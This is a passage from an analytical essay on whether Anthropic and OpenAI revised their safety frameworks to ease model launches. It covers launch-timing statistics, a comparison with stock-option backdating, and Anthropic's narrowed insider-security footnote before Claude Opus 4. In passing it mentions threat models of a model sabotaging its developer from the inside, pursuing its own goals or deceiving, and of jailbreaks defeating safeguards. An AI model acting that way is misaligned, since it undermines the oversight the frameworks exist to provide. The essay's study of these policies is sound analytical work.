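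The rule for which launches count as major matters at least as much. There is a decent argument for counting only models more capable than everything the developer had already released, because they are the most likely to reach a new threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 states that the model "does not advance our capability frontier". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Fable 5, released six weeks earlier. Leaving out these two models, along with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, reduces the 17 launches to 12.

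With a 14-day window, fewer days count as close to a launch, so chance should produce fewer hits. There are still four hits, because the 26 May revision came exactly 14 days before Fable 5. If each revision's chance of a hit is the share of days in its own period that are close to a launch, the probability of at least four hits drops from 30% to 6%. With a 13-day window, the May revision no longer counts and the probability rises to 17%.

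A conclusion that depends this much on one day is weak. The stricter rule may well be better for testing accommodation, and the timing looks somewhat more suspicious under it. An analyst who wants to use it should commit to the rule and a window now, then apply them to future revisions.

### Searching only around launches

The eight Anthropic revisions come from the company's own log, so the sample doesn't depend on when critics were paying attention. Lists of suspicious revisions compiled from news coverage tend to miss changes made in quiet months.

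The effect can be large. Suppose there are 40 unannounced edits across the industry, 10 of them close to a launch. If outsiders find 80% of those 10 but only 20% of the other 30, they will find eight edits near launches and six others. It will look as though 57% of edits happen near launches, when the true share is 25%.

The remedy is to compare saved copies of every framework at regular intervals, regardless of the news. Zhu's comparison of files replaced under the same address or label comes closest to this, because it didn't start from a list of launches. But such a comparison can only date an edit to the interval between two copies, so monthly copies can't show whether an edit came in the last week before a release.

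### The wrong dates

The figures above use effective dates, and using decision dates instead could add or remove hits. Version 2.0 took effect seven days before a launch, but it was a long rewrite, and if Anthropic had settled the text two weeks earlier, it would not count as a hit at 14 days. Version 3.0 counts as a miss because it took effect a week after Sonnet 4.6 came out. If Anthropic settled its text in late January, it would count as a hit because the decision fell in the two weeks before Opus 4.6 launched.

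Version 3.0 introduced a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives one of the original goals "as set on" 19 February 2026, so Anthropic had settled at least that goal five days before the policy took effect. The date is two days after the launch of Sonnet 4.6, but it doesn't show when the company decided to drop or change anything in the old policy.

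Launch dates can also be the wrong comparison, because they don't show when a company crossed a capability threshold. Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research, and it counts as a miss at 14 days because the next launch came 16 days later. But Zinner reports that METR, which reviewed part of Anthropic's unredacted risk report, considered it plausible that the company had crossed this threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Anthropic declared the threshold met only in November, in an amendment to its share prospectus, based on what it expected from future models. The revision may therefore have come seven days before the crossing, four months before it, or after it.

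### When dates did expose manipulation: stock options

In one well-known case, researchers found manipulation by looking mostly at dates. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. The option is worth more if that price is low, so executives benefit when their options are dated to a temporary low.

In 1997, David Yermack noticed that share prices tended to rise after large American companies granted options to their chief executives. He had studied 620 grants made between 1992 and 1994. He thought companies were making grants shortly before they announced good news. This explanation was reasonable, but it assumed that the recorded grant dates were accurate.

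In *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005), Erik Lie tested a larger sample of almost 6,000 grants to chief executives from 1992 to 2002. He compared each company's share price around the grant date with the price a standard model predicted from market movements. He separated grants made on a regular annual schedule from unscheduled ones, because nobody can easily choose the date of a scheduled grant.

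Lie found that returns were abnormally low before unscheduled grants and abnormally high afterwards, and that this pattern had strengthened over the years. The part of the returns that came from general market movements was also unusually low before the grants and high after them. Executives may know that their own company is about to announce good results, but they can't know that the entire market is about to rise, so Lie concluded that companies had chosen at least some of the dates in hindsight, a practice that became known as backdating.

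A change in the law then allowed a sharper test. Until 2002, companies could often wait until after the end of their financial year to report a grant, which left plenty of time to look back for a favourable date. From 29 August 2002, the American securities regulator required them to report grants within two business days. Randall Heron and Erik Lie compared grants from before and after that date in a 2007 paper, *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern around Executive Stock Option Grants?*

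If companies were really granting options just before good news, they could continue under the new rule and the pattern should survive, whereas if they were backdating, it should mostly disappear. Heron and Lie found that the pattern became much weaker. It vanished completely for grants reported within one day, but persisted for grants reported late and tended to grow with the delay. They attributed most of the original pattern to backdating.

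In 2006 journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* applied the method to individuals and estimated that one chief executive had about a one in 300 billion chance of receiving six such well-timed grants by luck. More than a hundred companies came under investigation in the following years.

### What the option researchers had

The option research covered thousands of grants, compared with eight revisions here. Share prices also exist for every trading day, so Lie could calculate how much an executive gained from one grant date over another. Nobody can put a comparable number on the benefit of relaxing a safety requirement on 14 May instead of 14 June. The calculation for Anthropic also counts tightenings and loosenings equally as hits, although only a loosening would make a launch easier.

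Lie used scheduled grants as a natural comparison group, but framework revisions have no equivalent yet because developers mostly choose when to revise. If the annual reviews in the European code of practice lead to changes on fixed dates, researchers could eventually compare those with unscheduled ones. A rule requiring a fixed period of notice before any change could also provide a test if it started on a known date and applied to several developers.

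Even then, the comparison would be limited, because backdating means putting a false date on a document, which the two-day rule made difficult. When Anthropic or OpenAI revises a framework shortly before a launch, the date is accurate, and the usual suspicion is that the company openly chose a convenient moment. This is closer to Yermack's original explanation, in which companies granted options before good news they already knew about. The two-day rule didn't stop companies from doing that, and accurate dates can't prove it. Investigators would have to find out what the directors knew on the day of the grant. For a safety framework, the equivalent evidence is the test results the company had when it approved the revision.

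## Did Anthropic lower its own requirement before releasing Claude Opus 4?

Yes, Anthropic lowered its requirement on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, by narrowing the range of thieves its security standard had to stop. Opus 4 was the first model it released under that standard. The company logged the change and gave its reasons. Critics and the company disagree about how much protection the change removed. Nobody outside the company knows whether Anthropic made the change because its security would have failed the old requirement.

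A second dispute broke out on launch day, over a promise from 2023 that Anthropic had withdrawn well before the release.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Version 1.0 includes a promise to define the fourth safety level before training a model that needs the third |
| 15 October 2024 | Version 2.0 replaces that promise with a weaker one |
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic releases the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
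| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet and warns that its next models may need the third level |
| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 drops the 2023 promise openly and adds new thresholds |
| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 narrows the security standard for the third level |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards |

### What the security standard required

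AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of stronger deployment and security standards that apply once a model reaches the novice weapons threshold. Anthropic had kept all its earlier models under ASL-2, which only requires security that stops most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 required the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the attackers the standard covers include hacktivists, organised cybercriminals, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees, along with state programmes that attack many targets at once. The standard does not cover states that single out Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

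To show that it met the standard, Anthropic had to map likely attacks and set up controls against them, such as access restrictions and traps for intruders. It also had to plan audits, including break-in attempts by outside experts. It expected this to take 5–10% of its staff. Employees then set out the case in a Safeguards Report.

On launch day Anthropic reported having more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and a rule that staff computers run only approved software. The company had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, such a limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. If a model's weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 gigabytes an hour, copying them out would take about four days. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and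 expected to reach a point "over time" where stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult.

### Two versions of a footnote

The revision of 14 May changed the footnote attached to "internal employees" but not the list of attackers. In the footnote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic had promised "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government or under its control. The October 2024 version had the same wording.

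In the new footnote, Anthropic promises robust controls only against "basic insider risk", which excludes insiders who are sophisticated or compromised by a state. "Sophisticated" now refers to an insider's access, regardless of skill. An insider is sophisticated if she has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access, so an intern who knows nothing about hacking could qualify.

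| Employee who might steal the weights | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process weights, and no state connection | Covered | Covered |
| Has such access or can request it, and has no state connection | Covered, as far as "most insider risk" extends | Excluded |
| Compromised by a state, but not highly sophisticated | Not excluded by the footnote | Excluded |
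| Compromised by a state and highly sophisticated | Excluded | Excluded |

The important change is in the second row. The change in the third row is probably minor, since the main text of both versions already excluded states that target Anthropic by compromising an insider.

How much the revision matters depends on what "most insider risk" meant. If, for example, employees with access account for 80% of the risk that an insider steals the weights, Anthropic could not have mitigated most of that risk without covering them, and the new footnote excludes most of what Anthropic had promised. If they account for only 30%, Anthropic could have kept its old promise by covering everyone else, and the revision is close to a clarification. The higher figure seems more realistic, because people who can reach the weights are in the best position to take them.

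The size of the excluded group is also unclear. Anthropic did not define "systems that process model weights" or say how many employees could get access. Its definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders overlap, because an employee who could request temporary access but has not done so fits both.

### Why lower a bar you already meet?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the case against Anthropic on 23 May, the day after the launch. His argument about compliance starts from the policy's procedure, which required Anthropic to have ASL-3 security, or temporary restrictions, in place as soon as it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

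Anthropic launched Opus 4 eight days after the 14 May revision. It presumably decided before the revision that the model needed ASL-3, since otherwise it would have had about a week to do everything that followed from that decision. The old wording therefore probably applied to Opus 4 for some time. The obvious explanation for the change is that Anthropic's security met only the new wording, in which case the company may have been breaking its policy until the day it revised it.

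Greenblatt presented this as a concern and not as a finding. He listed several ways in which Anthropic could have stayed in compliance:

- It may have had temporary measures that met the old bar but cost too much to keep up, and perhaps deleted copies of the weights held outside secure storage until the revision took effect.
- A late security assessment, beyond what the standard required, may have found a weakness. Anthropic could then have used temporary measures until it changed the text.
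- It may have made its decision about Opus 4 only after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, because delaying the tests until the bar was lower would be especially bad.

The first possibility is realistic. The policy allowed stopgaps such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and it required Anthropic to delete the weights if no stopgap was sufficient. Strict security can slow research a lot. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, one participant gave the example of having a randomly chosen colleague inspect every command before a researcher could work on the weights. A company might accept that for three weeks but not for a year.

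If this is what happened, Anthropic never broke its policy but still lowered the requirement because it could not comfortably meet it. Much of the argument about May 2025 treats whether Anthropic broke its policy and whether it changed the policy to fit its security as the same question.

Another possible explanation, which Greenblatt did not list, is that Anthropic first drafted the new footnote to fix an unworkable phrase it had noticed while preparing for launch. Staff writing the Safeguards Report had to show that they had mitigated "most insider risk", which nobody can measure, and a definition based on access is much easier to audit. This would explain why Anthropic added definitions, but not why it excluded people with access. Anthropic's own explanation also concerns which threats matter and does not mention auditing.

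In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security. It intended to remove persistent high-privilege access to the weights and grant only temporary access, with a justification and a colleague's approval for each request. These controls were aimed at the insiders the footnote later excluded. By launch day the two-person rule was in place, but Anthropic also listed "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats" among the things it would continue to improve. The company evidently had some protection against these insiders and wanted more. That is consistent with a failure to meet the old requirement, although a company that had met it could also have wanted to improve.

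### Was ASL-3 compulsory for Opus 4?

Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 crossed the novice weapons threshold. It described the safeguards as precautionary and provisional. It planned to keep testing the model, and might remove the safeguards if it concluded that the model fell short of the threshold.

Anthropic had also started work on the AI Safety Level 3 protections early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it took steps towards the standard because it expected its upcoming models to be increasingly likely to need it, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. Starting early is good preparation, and it makes a developer less likely to discover at the last minute that its security is far from adequate.

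The word "precautionary" also affects Greenblatt's argument. Anthropic points out that its policy lets it release a model under a higher standard even when it isn't sure the model needs one. If ASL-3 was purely voluntary for Opus 4, the company could not have broken the policy before 14 May, regardless of its security.

But the same announcement restates the rule, and the restatement undermines this defence. Anthropic must apply the higher standard if models reach a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" it. Opus 4 seems to meet the second condition, so Anthropic didn't need to find that the model had reached the threshold for the higher standard to apply.

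The duty would then have begun when Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. The policy allowed about a month for the tests and the decision, starting when a model became notably more capable than the last one tested. Anthropic says only that it made the decision "in the lead up to" the release, so outsiders cannot tell how long the old footnote applied to Opus 4, or whether it applied at all.

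Greenblatt did not think that weaker security for Opus 4 was itself a big deal. He guessed that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely to cross the same threshold, and considered their safeguards much worse. He worried instead that outsiders had to trust Anthropic about whether it was complying, and would still have to when models became far more dangerous.

### How much does theft of the weights matter?

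Anthropic justified the revision by arguing that protection against the excluded insiders was not warranted by either of the dangers ASL-3 security was meant to address. For weapons, its change log described the main danger as large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards on many questions, than through theft. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing the weights would not change the risk much.

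Greenblatt was "somewhat sympathetic" to this, but he pointed out that as models become more valuable, people will want to steal them for reasons unrelated to weapons, and the copies could spread widely. A theft is also harder to undo than a jailbreak. The deployment standard requires Anthropic to find and fix jailbreaks quickly, but it can't patch a stolen copy. So even if jailbreaks are much more common, the comparison in the change log leaves out part of the risk.

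Even a small number of employees poses a risk, because the weights need to be stolen only once. Employees' accounts are also a risk because, as Greenblatt noted, criminals typically break into a company by hacking an insider and using that person's access. He doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime if many employees could take the weights.

Anthropic could answer that a criminal using a hijacked account is still an outside attacker, so the standard covers him. But then its controls must stop someone with an engineer's access from taking the weights, and such controls would also stop many dishonest engineers. If the controls can't do this, Anthropic would not meet the rest of the standard, which is a bigger problem than the exclusion of insiders. A real insider does have some advantages, such as colleagues who trust her enough to approve her requests.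 But the cases are similar enough that the exclusion should save Anthropic less work than it appears to, provided Anthropic takes the remaining requirement seriously.

The other danger is a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic argued that the main risk is such a model sabotaging the company from the inside, which requires no theft. Greenblatt disagreed more strongly with this argument, because a model that could do a junior researcher's job cheaply and quickly might speed up AI development considerably, giving a less careful developer or a hostile government good reason to steal it.

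Greenblatt also argued that people were judging the standard against the wrong models. ASL-3 security has to be adequate for every model between the ASL-3 thresholds and the next ones up. For AI research, the next threshold was AI R&D-5, which Anthropic defined as making two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, in one year. That is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective training compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods). Models just short of that threshold would be extremely powerful, yet under the policy Anthropic could secure them with a standard that didn't account for employees with access. He thought AI R&D-4 should trigger ASL-4 security instead.

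In October 2024, Anthropic had a single threshold for models that could replace a junior researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress. It required at least ASL-3 security for both but expected to need protection against state-level thieves, especially in the second case. The March 2025 revision split the threshold in two and kept that expectation only for the higher one. A model that could replace a junior researcher now needed only ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. The change log described this as "additional detail". Six weeks later, the May revision weakened ASL-3 security itself. Within seven months, Anthropic had therefore twice lowered the security it planned for a model that could replace a junior researcher.

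None of this would have made Opus 4 harder to release, because Anthropic concluded that the model was below AI R&D-4. Only the weapons threshold mattered for Opus 4, and Anthropic's argument is strongest on that threshold.

### Which explanation fits the May revision?

Leaving the footnote unchanged in March 2025 counts against Anthropic more than changing it eight days before launch. The company revised the same document on 31 March, with the same two thresholds in it, and its later argument about weapons and sabotage did not depend on anything new. By 14 May, the main difference was that the standard was about to apply to a model for the first time. Someone probably compared the company's actual controls with the text that spring and found a gap, or at least a doubtful point.

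Several facts favour Anthropic. It stated in the change log that the revision excluded more people than before, and explained why, which is more than developers usually do, judging by Zhu's figures. In October 2024 it had also admitted finishing a set of tests three days late. Having disclosed a lapse that small, it might be expected to disclose a period of inadequate security, and its policy committed it to publishing information about possible violations periodically. It disclosed none in connection with the May revision.

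The most plausible explanation for the footnote is still that Anthropic lowered the requirement to accommodate Opus 4, perhaps also because it believed the old requirement was excessive. The evidence that Anthropic violated its policy is much weaker, because it depends on the date of the decision about Opus 4 and on any temporary measures, and Anthropic has published neither. A year later, its page of policy updates still called the change "a minor revision" and did not address either point.

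### The promise to define the next level first

On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely raised a different complaint in his newsletter, Obsolete. He wrote in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had released a model under ASL-3 without first defining ASL-4, despite having promised in 2023 to do so.

Anthropic (2023) introduced its first policy as a public commitment to a framework that would "evolve over time", but made a specific promise about ASL-4. Anthropic would define the evaluations for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and would do the same at each later level. These included "warning sign" evaluations, tests meant to show that a model was getting close to a dangerous ability. A company that commits to its tests in advance can't choose easier ones after it has seen what the model can do, and is less likely to be unprepared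 if a model skips a level.

Anthropic withdrew its promise about ASL-4 in two stages. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds and promised to assess any model that passed the ASL-3 thresholds against these "forthcoming" ones before deploying it. This moved the deadline from training to deployment, and Anthropic no longer had to publish evaluations first. That version's change log mentioned a general move away from prespecified tests, but did not mention the ASL-4 promise.

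On 31 March 2025 Anthropic said it had decided "not to maintain" the commitment, because capability thresholds don't naturally come in neat levels and the rule would add unnecessary complexity. Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the same revision it added a higher weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

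Few people seem to have noticed the change until Opus 4 came out. When Lovely asked about the promise, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred him to the October 2024 revision, although the clearest withdrawal of the promise came in March. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing its approval process for changes. Lovely later amended his article to acknowledge that Anthropic discussed the change in a redline on its website. A reader pointed out that the change log discussed it too.

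Another critic, Mikhail Samin, repeated the accusation on an online forum, where an Anthropic employee called it false. The employee said that the policy clearly specified the next thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both before release. Lovely answered that the original promise covered evaluations as well as thresholds. Anthropic had also not yet described the safeguards that CBRN-4 would require, but intended to do so in a future update. The AI R&D-4 example was confusing because that threshold required only ASL-3 security, despite the 4 in its name.

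Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had not abandoned the next level, and it had tests it could run on Opus 4. But it had promised in 2023 to define those tests before training, and it did not. This matters to a reader who took the promise literally, because tests chosen during or after training give weaker assurance.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically kept the promise, since it had never determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. That defence is doubtful because the 2023 wording set the deadline at the point where a model triggered the ASL-3 evaluations, which could happen well before anyone established that the model was dangerous. In any case, the promise was no longer in force when Anthropic released Opus 4.

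### Removing a clause months in advance

A test based on closeness to launch would miss this withdrawal. The March revision came 52 days before Opus 4, outside a 30-day window, and the October revision came 219 days before it. The October revision counts as a hit in a 14-day window only because Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later. That model stayed under ASL-2, so the promise about ASL-4 did not apply to it, and the test links the revision to the wrong model.

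A company that wanted to avoid a burdensome rule without attracting attention would do best to remove it early, logging the change in a quiet month when few people were reading the policy and no product depended on it. When the rule would have applied, the company could truthfully say it had dropped the rule long ago. But a company that revised its rules early for honest reasons would produce the same dates, and most people would praise it for giving notice.

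Dates relative to the threshold are more informative here. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35 days before the March revision, it acknowledged a very real possibility that its next models would need stronger safeguards. So when it withdrew the promise, it already had reason to think the promise would soon apply. Anthropic was also supposed to fulfill the promise before training, well before launch. It may have been training Opus 4 by the end of March, in which case the revision came close to when the promise would have applied, or even after it.

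It is unclear whether the promise would have delayed Opus 4. Writing down a set of evaluations is much less work than securing the weights against employees, and Anthropic had tests for the higher thresholds by the time of the release. The case that Anthropic changed its policy to accommodate the release is therefore weaker here than for the footnote. The company may have just found the old scheme of numbered levels awkward, as it claimed. It replaced the whole scheme with a different approach in 2026.

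### The rewrite of October 2024

The October 2024 version was a far larger revision than either of those in 2025. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented it as a more flexible approach that kept the central commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also admitted that it had fallen short of the old policy in four areas. Besides the late tests, the replaced placeholder tasks and the missing safety buffer, some tests had lacked basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several answers.

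Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It also changed the policy's text in three of the areas, and for the fourth, the missing methods, it began tracking the gaps systematically. These changes often brought the policy closer to what the company had already been doing. They look like accommodation, though Anthropic published the lapses alongside them, so readers could judge each one for themselves.

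The clearest example is the testing interval, which Anthropic doubled to six months after missing the old deadline. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compared AI companies' safety commitments, thought six months was fine for the time being. But in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), he objected that Anthropic would "routinely" check whether a full evaluation was due, without stating how often. If it checked every two months, it might check at five and a half months, find that nothing was due, and not check again until seven and a half.

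An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already amounted to requiring a full assessment at least every six months. Another participant thought the change was meant to set a date for starting the tests, because the old rule had set a date for finishing them when nobody knew how long they would take. That would make a three-day lapse understandable, but it would also make the real interval somewhat longer than six months.

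The rewrite also changed the ASL-3 security standard. The 2023 policy had listed specific security measures, while the new one mostly described the result Anthropic had to achieve and the attackers it had to stop. Stein-Perlman first found this too vague to count as a real commitment. He then changed his mind because nobody could know in advance which measures would work best, though he thought a strong version would need outside auditors. Under a standard like this, the security required depends largely on which attackers are listed. The later footnote excluding a group of insiders, added in May 2025, mattered more as a result, because it changed one of the few parts of the standard that remained precise.

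The changes to ASL-3 didn't affect the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a week later, but Anthropic had also loosened two rules that did apply to it, the testing interval and the commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation. Neither change gives much reason to suspect that Anthropic loosened the rules to allow the release. The old interval would at most have required another round of tests, and the company's review of the first year reported no failure to protect its models against distillation. If the launch influenced the rewrite at all, it probably affected the publication date.

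## Did OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025 change what o3 had to pass the next day?

OpenAI's rewrite changed which tests o3 had to pass, but the old version would probably have allowed its release too. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, a shorter gap than before any of Anthropic's launches. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and could browse the web and run code.

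In the models' system card, OpenAI (2025) describes the release as the first under version 2. METR's outside testing alone took 15 days, and OpenAI ran its own automated tests throughout training, so OpenAI must have settled on the new categories, at least in draft, well before it published them. Version 2 uses o3 as an example of a model it covers. OpenAI clearly had o3 in mind when it wrote version 2, but that doesn't mean it wrote any clause to help o3 pass.

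### What OpenAI rewrote

| Subject | Version 1 (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical; AI self-improvement |
| Rule for release | Risk after safeguards must be Medium or lower | A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
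| Versions of the model to test | Includes versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | A version that rarely refuses; fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |
| Less careful rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions |
| Misaligned models in internal use | One sentence, for Critical risk | Safeguards before large-scale internal use at High cyber capability |

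The release rule attracted the most attention, but it changed less than Fortune's report suggests. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing high-risk ones. However, "High" means different things in the two versions. In version 1, OpenAI scored a model's risk before and after adding safeguards, and the limit applied to the score after safeguards. In version 2, High describes what the model can do without safeguards. A model with High capability could therefore pass under either version if its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that releasing a model only to trusted users might be a sufficient safeguard.

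In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new rule both "a rather large retreat on the commitments" and "not a functional change". Both descriptions are defensible. OpenAI gave up a limit that anyone could understand, but it could have released mostly the same models under either rule.

The larger change was in how OpenAI has to show that its safeguards work. Under version 1, it would rerun its tests of dangerous abilities on the safeguarded model. The results for o3 show why this method was weak. A "helpful-only" version, trained to answer even unsafe requests, scored above 20% on every stage of a test on creating biological threats, while the versions OpenAI meant to launch refused every question on operational planning. Rerunning the test would have shown that the model refuses direct requests, but it would have shown little about what a determined user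 could get from it with a jailbreak. Version 1 did call for testing the "worst known case", though it gave few details.

In version 2, OpenAI calls the old method flawed and promises to assess each safeguard separately, for example by paying experts to attack it or measuring how fast staff fix a known jailbreak. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that this was an improvement but objected that OpenAI never specified how much assurance would count as "sufficiently" minimizing the risk. The old method, though poor, did produce a score that could exceed a limit.

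OpenAI wrote in its change log that it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework. This is odd, because Medium had been the release limit, and OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* quotes the rule. The explanation makes sense only if OpenAI meant that the limit had never stopped a release.

### Would the old version have stopped o3?

The best evidence is OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 50 days before o3's release, which covers a research assistant built on an early version of o3. OpenAI assessed the assistant under version 1 and rated it Medium in all four categories, which was low enough to release.

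| Version 1 category | Early o3 in February | Released o3 in April | Likely version 1 score for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Medium | Below High (biological and chemical only) | Medium |
| Cybersecurity | Medium | Below High | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Below High (AI self-improvement only) | Medium, with some room for argument |
| Persuasion | Medium | No result reported | Probably Medium |

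In biology, OpenAI found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, which is almost exactly version 1's definition of Medium risk. The High level began at helping people with only basic training, and OpenAI thought several of its tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of this.

Under version 1, a model could also reach High by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI removed that criterion, so new threats now count only at Critical, and only if they are highly dangerous. This made High harder to reach in this respect, though Mowshowitz thought the biological thresholds had become stronger. None of the four biology tests OpenAI reported for o3 measured the ability to invent a threat, so the system card doesn't show whether o3 would have met that part of the old definition. The February rating is some reassurance, because the old definition still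 applied then.

o3 was a better hacker than its predecessors. It solved 59% of professional-level challenges when it had 12 attempts at each. OpenAI also built two simulated networks for it to break into, and o3 failed on both, even with a rough plan of attack. It succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the code. Under version 1, a High model could carry out a whole operation against hardened targets from a detailed strategy, without human help. The simulated networks were much easier than that, with administrator passwords lying on an unprotected server in one case.

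Autonomy is harder to judge. One of version 1's examples of High was a pull request (a proposed change to OpenAI's code) that would train an improved model. By April, o3 could reproduce 44% of a set of real pull requests by OpenAI employees. But people had written instructions for each of those tasks, while High required open-ended and novel work. On a test of replicating AI research papers from scratch, o3 scored only 18%. A strict assessor might have hesitated to rate o3 Medium, but OpenAI would probably have done so again.

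OpenAI published nothing about the finished model's persuasiveness. In version 1, Medium meant writing roughly as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and High meant matching someone who could change opinion across a country. It seems unlikely that o3 went from Medium to High in 50 days.

OpenAI's old rules would very likely have allowed o3's release as well, so the timing of the rewrite, one day before the release, is misleading. The evidence for this is weaker for persuasion than for the other categories, because the revision removed OpenAI's reason to publish a persuasion result.

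### Could the old version have delayed it?

OpenAI already had persuasion tests from February and could have repeated them fairly quickly. Fine-tuning could have caused a longer delay, because in version 1 OpenAI had promised to test versions of each model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards. In version 2, it promises to approximate what an attacker could get from the model, using the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses. It mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when it releases the weights.

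Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Goldman and Kahn reported. He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

In its log, OpenAI describes the same change as providing "more detail" on how it brings out a model's abilities. It reasons that tests should match the access attackers will have. Someone who can only send questions to a model can't retrain it, and if OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune it, the framework may require a new assessment. This is reasonable for ordinary users but not for thieves, because anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune them. OpenAI relies partly on these tests to decide whether a model needs High security, so if the tests underestimate what the model could do after a thief fine-tunes it, OpenAI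 may protect it too weakly.

OpenAI tested o3 with what it calls custom post-training, and gives the helpful-only version as an example. Removing a model's refusals is different from training it on, say, virology protocols, so version 1 of the framework, read literally, might have required more tests before the release.

But there is little reason to think OpenAI would have waited for them. Stein-Perlman writes that the company had ignored its promise about fine-tuning while it was in force, as well as its promise to have independent auditors check its results. OpenAI did give outside groups access to o3, including METR and the British and American government institutes, but they ran their own tests and didn't audit OpenAI's. The old audit clause also set no deadline for o3, because it let OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decide how often audits took place.

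If Stein-Perlman is right, the revision made the text match what OpenAI was already doing, so it accommodated the company's habits more than o3. The change is less visible than it should be because the change log omits the audit promise. Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the log.

OpenAI was under some pressure to test faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests partly because it releases models more often, with experts doing slower studies only when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. Relying on automated tests would matter more for a long series of releases than for o3, which outside experts had already tested.

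### Persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion because it wanted the framework to cover only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. "This is not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI," OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal told Axios (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025).

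Several experts told Fortune that removing persuasion was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. An anonymous researcher thought the change was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with weapons. Stein-Perlman also agreed with the removal but remained somewhat worried about deception.

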